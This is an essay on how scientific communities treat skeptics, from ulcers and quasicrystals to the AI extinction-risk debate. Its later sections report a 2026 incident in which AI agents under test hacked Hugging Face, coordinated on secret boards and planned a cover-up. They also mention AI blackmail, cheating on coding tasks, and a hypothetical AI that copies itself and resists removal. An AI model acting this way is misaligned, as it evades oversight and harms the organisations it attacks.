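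People who had similar ideas before Marshall and Warren did worse. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg found curved bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients in Boston, and his chief told him to stick to cardiology. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from the late 1950s. He could not get a medical journal to publish his results, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980, before Marshall and Warren published anything.

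A post about Lykoudis on Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors, discusses a commenter's argument that treating ulcers with antibiotics contradicted the accepted explanation but none of the data. The post's writer accepts the distinction between contradicting an explanation and contradicting data, but doubts that it fits ulcers so neatly. Doctors did have some contrary evidence, because drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers. The distinction is still useful for comparing Marshall with Duesberg. Marshall's claim was compatible with the success of those drugs, since ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking them, whereas by 1995 Duesberg had to explain away the results themselves.

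### Linus Pauling and the impossible crystals

In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman, working in the United States, fired electrons through a metal alloy and saw a pattern with tenfold symmetry, which textbooks said no crystal could produce. Scientists at the time defined a crystal as a structure that repeats at regular intervals, like tiles on a floor, and some shapes cannot fill a floor this way. Each corner of a regular pentagon measures 108 degrees, so three pentagons around a point leave a gap and four overlap.

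Shechtman's alloy was a quasicrystal, an ordered structure that never exactly repeats. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the head of his research group gave him a crystallography textbook to read and, a few days later, told him to leave the group. Technion's *The Quasicrystal Caucus* recounts that the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a paper by Shechtman and Ilan Blech in the summer of 1984. That November, *Physical Review Letters* published the discovery in a different paper, which they wrote with two colleagues.

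Other laboratories could make the alloy quickly, and within days scientists called Shechtman to say they had seen the same pattern. By 1986 they were holding international meetings on quasicrystals, according to the American Physical Society's *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*. Shechtman calls the opposition fierce in *Nobel Laureate Perspective*, but he told an interviewer for Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman* that the criticism was not that bad and that the unpleasant period lasted about a year and a half.

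Linus Pauling, an American chemist with two Nobel prizes, held out longest against quasicrystals. He said that there were none, "only quasi-scientists". Ordinary crystals can grow together at different angles, and Pauling argued that such a cluster would produce the forbidden symmetry. *Nature* printed this proposal in 1985. It required the ordinary crystals to have an enormous repeating unit, with 820 atoms in one version.

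Researchers could test this because repeating units of that size should leave traces in precise X-ray measurements. From 1987 they could make larger and more perfect quasicrystals, and the measurements did not fit Pauling's clusters. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal so that the structure no longer had to repeat. Shechtman's critics had lost the argument within about ten years of his first observation. Pauling kept objecting until he died in 1994. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011.

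Here the persistent skeptic was the most eminent person in the dispute. Crystallographers did not need to silence him, because his objection led to predictions that others could test without his consent. His insults may have discouraged some young scientists from entering the field, but it grew anyway. Duesberg's colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on his agreement, but it took years longer to collect, and patients and governments had to decide what to do in the meantime.

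In all these disputes, a skeptic's rank was a poor guide to whether they were right. Duesberg belonged to the National Academy, and according to Chronicles his supporters included the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis. *The Nobel Prize-winning scientists who ruined their legacies by staying alive* (Williamson, 2026) describes other laureates who went on to promote pseudoscience. If research communities had listened to skeptics in proportion to their prizes, they would have heard a lot from Pauling and Mullis and very little from Marshall, who was a trainee doctor when he began working with Warren.

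### The skeptics nobody remembers

Writers can choose a case to support either policy. Marshall's case seems to show that communities should be patient with outsiders, while Duesberg's seems to show that patience leads to deaths. Communities cannot use either case to estimate how often skeptics are right, because the skeptics people remember are not a random sample.

*The Shackles of Peer Review* (2023) concludes that a minority of unconventional outsiders often leads the way to great discoveries. Its evidence is ideas that scientists once dismissed and later accepted, and it mistakenly leaves out the outsiders whose ideas were wrong.

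Suppose that 1,000 people reject the core claims of various sciences, and ten of them are right. Historians write about eight of those ten, because they changed a field. They also write about eight of the 990 who were wrong, because those eight were famous or did serious harm. Most of the other 982 wrote letters that nobody kept. Half of the skeptics in the history books were therefore right, compared with one in a hundred of all the skeptics.

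The answer depends on the assumptions, and nobody knows the real numbers. Correct skeptics can be forgotten too, as Lykoudis and Freedberg might have been if Marshall and Warren had not succeeded later. To get better evidence than anecdotes, researchers need to start with a whole group of scientists or papers before anyone knows how they will turn out.

### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die". Earlier tests had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the more ordinary progress of biomedical research. They identified 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

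For each paper that a star scientist had led in the five years before dying, they used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic and treated these as a small subfield. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use data on who cited or worked with whom. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who had not died, matching the papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations.

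After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Most of these other scientists had done little or no work in the subfield before. The number of their papers in the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

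The stars had probably not kept outsiders out by blocking their papers or grants. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on NIH funding panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. The increase in outsiders' papers was larger after the deaths of the most eminent stars. It also seemed to disappear where the star's collaborators had sat on funding panels, although there were few such subfields.

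A field can therefore publish every paper that outsiders submit and still miss out on papers that they decide not to write. The deterrent may be a defender of the core claim, a celebrated skeptic like Pauling, or anyone else whose presence makes a subject look unwelcoming.

But the newcomers were not necessarily skeptics. They mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and did not generally overturn accepted findings. Their total output did not increase, because they wrote less in other areas. Azoulay and colleagues therefore decline to say whether science gained overall, and point out that a leading figure may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions. High citation counts show that other scientists used a paper, but they don't establish that its findings were true.

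Newer research suggests that power matters at least as much as age in scientists' resistance to new ideas. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which examines computer science during the rise of deep learning, concludes that resistance often depends on established scientists' position and influence, not on their age alone. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Shared Leadership in Scientific Teams* (2023) summarises an early version of a study of individual careers by Haochuan Cui and colleagues, which found that ageing scientists preferred to cite older papers and senior ones criticised new ideas. *Science* published the study in 2026, but some of its evidence uses an index of how "disruptive" a paper is, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes that such indexes measure innovation.

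### Papers that journals turned away

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) measured rejection more directly. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Those journals published 62, other journals eventually published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

The editors and reviewers judged well on average, since papers they rated more highly later received more citations. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers in the group, and editors turned down 12 of these without sending them to reviewers.

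The three journals accepted only about 8 percent of the manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere. If editors had picked that 8 percent at random, they would have missed all 14 top papers about a third of the time (0.92¹⁴ ≈ 0.31). The result therefore suggests that editors had little ability to recognise the most important work, but it does not show that they were biased against it. Even without bias, this is worrying because publication in a famous journal tends to attract citations.

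*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* is more favourable to editors. It used questionnaires to trace manuscripts in ecology, and found that editors were only 23 percent as likely to reject a future high-impact paper without review as an ordinary one. Only 3.8 percent of rejected papers later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. However, *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they screened the same submissions. Many authors depend on these quick judgments. *Science*, for example, rejects about 80 percent of submissions before peer review, according to the University of Vermont.

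Studies of rejected papers also have a survivorship problem, because an unpublished paper collects few citations, however good it is. The problem is much larger in AI research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading AI conference, and found that 71.2 percent never reappeared on a preprint server or in an indexed publication. The papers that did reappear looked statistically similar to accepted ones. This could mean that reviewers often reject good work, or that authors know which of their rejected papers are worth another try.

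A few of the rejected papers that survived became very influential. *ReviewGuard* (2026) mentions MMBench, a test of AI models that interpret images, which has received 1,618 citations since its rejection. *ReviewGuard* warns that such examples do not prove the original reviewers wrong. Researchers often cite a test because they have used it, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked for changes that made it better.

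None of these studies separates papers that attack a core claim from ordinary papers that an editor found uninteresting. They do show how much authors rely on other outlets. Four out of five manuscripts that the medical journals rejected were published elsewhere, as were Marshall's and Shechtman's findings, but Lykoudis never found a publisher. A rejection is least dangerous when another editor who does not share the first one's assumptions can consider the work and publish it where the first editor's readers are likely to see it. In a small field where the same few people review papers, award grants and run the main forum, one group's poor judgment can shut a skeptic out everywhere.

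## How have AI risk researchers and their skeptics treated each other?

Unlike the disputes over ulcers and quasicrystals, the dispute over AI risk is still unresolved. AI risk researchers' core claim is that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. They and their skeptics have argued for more than twenty years, mostly on mailing lists, forums and blogs, so outsiders can still read much of what they wrote to each other.

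### Two critics on one page

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, an organisation that advises donors, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but he later changed his mind and it turned to making future AI safe. Karnofsky would not recommend it to donors because he doubted that its work reduced the danger. He suggested that engineers could build "tool AI", which would give people information and leave them to act on it.

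Karnofsky had shown a draft to the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, who broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct or that the institute had never clearly answered them. LessWrong readers upvoted the critique, and both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky published long replies that summer.

Richard Loosemore, who taught mathematics and physics at Wells College and had published on AI, commented that Karnofsky had not gone far enough. The institute assumed that a "utility function", a formula that scores every possible outcome, would drive future AI. Loosemore thought engineers would probably use other mechanisms, which might be very stable and therefore safe. He said that after he raised this in 2005 and 2006, Yudkowsky denounced him, banned him from the SL4 mailing list and forbade other members to discuss him. He called the institute's supporters "cult-like" and predicted that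 readers would vote his comment down until it was almost invisible.

The quarrel before the ban concerned a psychology experiment, not AI risk. In the experiment, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Loosemore suggested that people take plain "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. In an email of 25 August 2006, Yudkowsky replied that researchers had ruled this out long ago, called Loosemore "rather ignorant" of the field and told him to read the literature. Loosemore protested that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim he had not made. By Loosemore's account, Yudkowsky banned him after he proposed that an outside expert settle the matter.

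Yudkowsky was therefore judging an argument he was part of. Someone who had read many of the emails recalled in 2012 that Loosemore had often disagreed undiplomatically, but that Yudkowsky had labelled him a stupid troll, "which he obviously was not". The same person said that members posted less for months and that many moved to a new list started by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Another commenter pointed out that people often leave after a public quarrel whoever is at fault, so the departures do not show that members thought Loosemore was right.

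### Tone, standing or content

Karnofsky was polite, while Loosemore accused people of slander and suppression. Loosemore's manner mattered more than his technical point to at least one reader, who voted for his 2012 comment because the criticism seemed reasonable, then changed the vote after reading the discussion below it. The reader objected to serious accusations without links that would let others check them.

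The two also differed in standing. Karnofsky could influence donors, so the institute had a practical reason to answer him. Loosemore had academic qualifications, but many people in the discussion knew him mainly as the man Yudkowsky had banned. By his account, the institute's supporters kept mentioning the ban when he tried to discuss AI.

Another episode shows that content was not the whole explanation. Loosemore had written on LessWrong that Yudkowsky misunderstood an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Readers voted his comments down, and the site hid those that scored below −3 unless people clicked to read them. According to Loosemore, Chalmers then joined the discussion and made the same point, but readers did not vote his comments down. Muehlhauser attributed this to readers finding Chalmers's comments valuable even when they disagreed. Chalmers was also the best available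 authority on his own argument, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a commenter's standing from the effect of the comments' quality.

A commenter suggested that Loosemore open an account under another name and make his technical criticism without mentioning his credentials or how he had been treated. That would have been a reasonable test of whether readers were reacting to the argument or to him. It would also have required him to drop his complaint about the ban, which several readers thought partly justified.

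How researchers received these critics was a poor guide to how well their ideas would hold up. AI companies now sell agents that act for hours on a person's behalf, so Karnofsky's tool AI doesn't describe their products well. Loosemore was right to doubt that engineers would build AI around a hand-written utility function, since modern language models learn from examples and feedback. But nobody has shown that these models are as stable as he hoped, and they don't use the mechanism he had in mind.

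Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. By then he had made it a priority for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that became one of the field's largest funders. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His conversion shows how much a community can gain by answering a critic, though it does not show that the core claim is true. Nobody knows whether a patient answer in 2006 would have had a similar effect on Loosemore or Yudkowsky.

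### Critics who post less

A community can also lose critics without banning them. In late 2025 a LessWrong user wrote that more than one excellent critic of pessimism about AI had cut back on posting because it was "grueling / unrewarding". The user thought the site had lower standards for arguments that AI will cause disaster than for arguments that it won't, and that prominent pessimists were allowed to be ruder than other people. A moderator agreed that the "default direction" was towards evaporative cooling, in which a group's dissenters gradually leave, and said the site should probably try more deliberately to prevent it.

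The moderators already gave a small preference to new authors with new perspectives when choosing posts to feature. One member of the team also tried to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently, but could not tell whether this corrected for bias too little or too much. These efforts do not help much if the problem is how ordinary members vote and reply.

LessWrong readers can vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, but a post has only one score. Several people thought readers were therefore voting down good posts because they disagreed with them. A moderator replied that a post makes many claims, so a single agreement score would mean little. That is true, but a meaningless agreement score would do less harm than a single overall score that makes skeptical posts harder to find. The Effective Altruism Forum allows both kinds of vote on posts, so somebody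 could compare how similar skeptical posts do on the two sites.

The evidence that critics had withdrawn was thin. The user named nobody in public and gave no count, and the moderator asked for the names privately to judge the size of the loss. There is also evidence that doubt could be popular on the site. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, June 2025) proposed that members seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in 2025. The post scored 228 and drew 146 comments. But Valentine said he did not mean to challenge the focus immediately, and had already ordered Yudkowsky's forthcoming book. The response to such a friendly doubter tells us little about how members would treat someone who thinks the core claim is wrong.

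### Can evidence count against the claim?

Three critics who do think so are Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. In November 2025, they published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founders have a commercial interest in the question, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

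Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. They compare it with evolution, which favoured humans who had children but also left them with a taste for ice cream. They think a powerful AI with strange goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them, and that engineers would have only one chance to prevent this because they could not correct an AI that was able to resist.

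Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain very little of what a brain learns. They think training is more like raising a child because it adjusts every connection in an artificial network, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. They also expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which engineers can notice and correct problems.

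Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes its theory impossible to test. The book treats friendly behaviour in present systems as weak evidence because companies train them to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that by this reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have a long record of what colleagues do with cookies and no record of what machines more capable than humans do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of bad behaviour by current AI as support for their theory, including blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. If friendly behaviour is weak evidence, they need to explain why bad behaviour is stronger evidence. They could answer that companies train against bad behaviour, so it is more surprising when it appears. Barnett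 and colleagues object instead that blackmail and cheating are familiar human vices, not signs of an alien mind.

When a member republished the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, several people engaged with its argument. One replied that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that skeptics dismiss experiments that do produce it as artificial. Another thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's goals were alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. A third offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Critics should want responses like these, and Barnett and colleagues received them even though they had also compared the book to theology.

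### A twenty-year ban

The Effective Altruism Forum is the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. In October 2022 its moderators banned the philosopher Émile Torres until October 2042. Torres had become one of the movement's harshest critics, but had once been on its side. When the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed many fears of extinction in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Torres wrote a long rebuttal. A forum member called it excellent, but not warm or charitable enough to persuade the public.

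The moderators' stated reason was that Torres had used a second account to evade an earlier ban. They said they could no longer trust Torres to follow the forum's rules. Ban evasion is a matter of conduct, so moderators can check for it without judging anyone's opinions, much as internet engineers could check whether Daniel Bernstein's emails carried a forbidden notice.

The twenty-year length of the ban is harder to justify. Two months later the moderators banned another member for ten years for evading a ban with several new accounts. In the argument that followed, one person complained that the moderators had banned a critic for twenty years but taken no meaningful action against an insider who repeatedly broke the rules. A second person doubted that anyone had gone unpunished for worse behavior. A third suggested an indefinite suspension that the member could appeal after a suitable period,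 which would protect the forum equally well and let a reformed critic return sooner.

When the forum's moderators knew people suspected of voting from several accounts, only part of the team learned who the suspects were, and the moderators who decided the cases saw anonymised information. A community could do the same with critics accused of evading a ban. Anonymity would work less well for accusations of rudeness, because moderators would often recognise a well-known critic's arguments.

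### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker continued to doubt the core claim after 2018. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who accepts that claim, had once defended listening to him anyway. *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, reproduces a passage in which Alexander described Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for readers to evaluate. If half of the ideas are false, Alexander wrote, it is best if they are obviously false, because readers can then reject them quickly.

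Alexander had lost patience with Pinker by 20 September 2026, when he wrote on X that Pinker had spent long enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that people feared AI because they were male and that their unconventional lives made them untrustworthy.

Pinker (2026) refused six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought they reward clever insults, turn a complicated question into two sides and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. If they were going to bet, he wanted to bet on checkable predictions rather than audience votes. He apologised for any unintended offence and said he had never criticised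 Alexander publicly. But he still thought most of the disaster scenarios were preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

In his 6 October reply in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and wanted to read it aloud to him and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He was demanding accountability, and the letter served that purpose better than a live debate would have, because readers could compare Pinker's words with what had happened since.

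Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander answered that his own case did not need a theory of intelligence. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will exceed humans. He added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, much as different mental abilities are correlated in people and in rats.

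Alexander then went through Pinker's predictions. Pinker had begun to doubt further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the two men discussed early models' failure to add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander predicted larger models would manage such problems, and Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

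Pinker replied seven weeks later, on 23 November, with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which would take most people 52 minutes to read, compared with eight for his first letter. In the opening part, headed "Really? Really?", he used Alexander's own method against him. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI appears friendly, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away, and that Alexander had elsewhere put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three.

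The title gives the year the forecasters thought AI was most likely to reach the crucial level of ability, not the year they expected human extinction. Their median dates were later, as Pinker acknowledged. If AI has not reached that level by the end of 2027, their most likely date will have been wrong, but this will not disprove their estimate of extinction. Alexander could use Pinker's old predictions against him because people could check them within a few years.

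Alexander and Pinker agreed on more than their tone suggested. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) points out that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. It also quotes Pinker's description of numerical estimates of extinction as "moods with decimal points". Neither man seems to have persuaded the other of much. On 27 November, Shermer released a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), in which Pinker made his case again.

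Still, the exchange probably did more than a debate would have. Each man quoted the other's strongest statements, had time to check them, and replied to particular claims. It took each of them many hours, but hundreds of thousands of people may read writers like them. On LessWrong, by contrast, few people besides the moderators were still voting after the third reply.

### The pioneer with no worries

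Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini reports that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. In her interview with him, which *Fortune* published on 1 October 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about that summer's accidents, in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers.

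In the most serious of these accidents, about 1,200 OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, describes how they coordinated on secret message boards and planned to cover up what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, felt that it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

LeCun thought the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed the companies for testing them in badly designed enclosures. He called the accidents "totally preventable". He had given Stuart Russell a similar answer about the coffee robot, saying that clever engineers would not leave out the safeguards. But the people who built the leaky enclosures worked at the leading AI companies, which counts against that answer. He can still argue that they will learn from their mistakes.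 Cotra worries that a future group of agents might hide its tracks better, so that nobody learns in time.

LeCun also called effective altruism "super toxic" and called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded" and "crazy". His manner gives researchers a reason to avoid him but not to ignore his argument. He is also one of the most eminent people in the field, so he will reach a large audience whether or not they answer him.

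Yann LeCun has made a large concession about what AI can do. He said in Seoul on 12 October that AI merely replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He maintained that an AI takeover was science fiction, because progress happens gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine could appear suddenly.

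### Too pessimistic for the pessimists

Some people feel shut out because they are more worried than the researchers. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, funnyfranco (2025) argues that safety researchers welcome pessimism only if it leaves room for a solution. A researcher may say that humanity might not survive, but anyone who says that extinction is practically certain becomes "a defeatist, a crank, a demotivator". funnyfranco adds that nobody gets a grant for concluding that a problem is insoluble. Readers gave the post a score of −5.

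The point about grants is plausible, since a funder who pays people to solve a problem will hear less often from those who think it has no solution. But pessimists have still spoken publicly. Yudkowsky, the best-known person in the field, wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks humanity could survive by not building superintelligence, while funnyfranco thinks competition makes building it nearly inevitable.

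The essay's anonymous writer, who has no position in the field, attributes rejection to discomfort with the conclusion and to academics who demand data about machines that do not yet exist. A critic who takes all disagreement as a sign of fear can dismiss any reply. Voters may have scored the essay down for that reason or because they disliked its conclusion, and the score alone does not show which.

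### The campaign against people who warn

Most of the exclusion described so far took place inside communities that accept the core claim. In September 2026, a much larger group tried to discredit people who warn about AI risk. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts received more than 173 million views and soon drew a hostile response.

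Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted the attacks into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the political left. All nine types increased suddenly after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, to political groups it funds, or to the White House. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

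Johnston founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and selected the posts by searching for the attacks he wanted to study. His data show who took part, but the timing does not prove that anyone organised the attacks, since a post that famous would provoke many people at once. He also found prominent participants with no known links to industry, and acknowledged that the groups warning about AI have wealthy backers of their own.

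Several well-known skeptics also attributed the warnings to the motives or character of the people who gave them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" of doomsday and that the AI leaders who warned of it must have ulterior reasons, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang has a motive too, because AI developers would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down. Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that many of the young people at AI companies were naive and not real engineers, and that resigning let them feel virtuous.

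In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered the charge about corporate motives by pointing out that many of the company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to companies, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or higher. The survey makes a corporate plot a poor explanation for the fear of AI, though it does not show that these researchers are right.

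The psychologist Gary Marcus, a skeptic who thinks talk of imminent extinction is a fantasy that distracts people from real harms, handled the matter better. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) first corrects false claims about Coxon, including the claim that he had been a junior employee. It also separates what Coxon could know, such as what his colleagues believed, from speculation. People on either side could do the same, and those who call their opponents "doomers" or "deniers" would then have to start by describing what those opponents think.

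### What 2026 settled

Critics who predicted after GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4 that AI progress was about to stall were wrong each time. Researchers can now answer people who say that language models can't reason about simple arithmetic with a link to the results, instead of writing a fresh reply. Alexander still expects progress to slow eventually at some higher level, but sees no good reason to think this will happen just before AI overtakes people.

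The accidents of 2026 settled the narrower point that AI agents can deceive people, work together and break into computers their makers never meant them to touch. Skeptics can no longer call this purely hypothetical. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, so by their own standard such attacks now deserve more attention. But people also discovered and investigated the attacks, as Barnett and colleagues would expect if engineers can correct problems along the way.

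Nothing that happened in 2026 settled whether AI will cause extinction. Suppose one person thinks the chance is 25 percent over the next twenty years and another thinks it is 1 percent, each spread evenly. The first expects a risk of about 1.4 percent per year, and the second about 0.05 percent. After a safe year, somebody who had found the two views equally credible should lower their confidence in the first only from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent.

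Each side is tempted to treat an opponent's mistake on one question as evidence that the opponent is wrong on another. Pinker misjudged how fast AI would improve, and Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models that would be so easy to make friendly. These mistakes are relevant when Pinker next predicts what AI will be unable to do, or when Yudkowsky and Soares next predict how it will behave. But Pinker's mistake is weak evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn on the people who built it.

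## How can a community decide when results come too slowly to show who is right?

A community that waits to see whether a core claim is true may learn little for years. Suppose one side puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year, skeptics put it at 0.1 percent, and an onlooker finds the two views equally credible. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰) on the worried view and 99 percent (0.999¹⁰) on the skeptical one. If ten such years pass, the onlooker multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances, about 0.91, so even odds become about 48 to 52 in the skeptics' favor.

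After a century without a catastrophe, the odds would be only 71 to 29 in the skeptics' favor, and the onlooker would have to wait about 325 years to be 95 percent sure that the skeptics were right. A catastrophe would multiply the odds against the skeptics by ten, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to use that evidence.

A community can learn faster from nearer events that the two sides expect at different rates. Suppose the worried side sees a 30 percent chance each year of a serious warning, such as an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists removal, and the skeptics see a 10 percent chance. Someone who began by thinking each side equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a warning, give the worried side a 7 percent chance. A warning in the first year would instead raise that chance to 75 percent. It is hard to find an event like this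 that both sides accept as evidence about the core claim.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts on a particular threat or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts and explained them to one another, and the institute rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

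According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 9 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups differed by a larger factor on extinction, at 6 percent against 1 percent, and on a catastrophe caused by AI, at 12 percent against about 2 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow these gaps.

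By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the Institute could compare short-term accuracy with views about the long term. Some of the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
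| When will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | July 2025 | Gave this a 2.3% chance | Gave this an 8.6% chance |
| How far will AI progress on four tests, including the Olympiad? | Faster than most expected | Gave these results a 9.7% chance on average | Gave them 24.6% on average |
| What will a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
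| How much carbon dioxide will machines take from the air in 2024? | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

In every row, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI might therefore reflect knowledge of AI, or a tendency to expect a lot from the technology they study. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

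The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A community therefore can't use the tournament to find out whose fears are most credible. But the result is poor evidence that forecasting skill stops mattering over longer periods. Participants differed little in accuracy, and many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

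In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters were again too cautious, and they and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Like Pinker's earlier misses, this record counts against predictions that AI is about to stall, but not against a skeptic who expects rapid progress that people can control.

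### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Institute used an adversarial collaboration to try to find out why the two camps disagreed. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test in advance. The test is usually an experiment, but here the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

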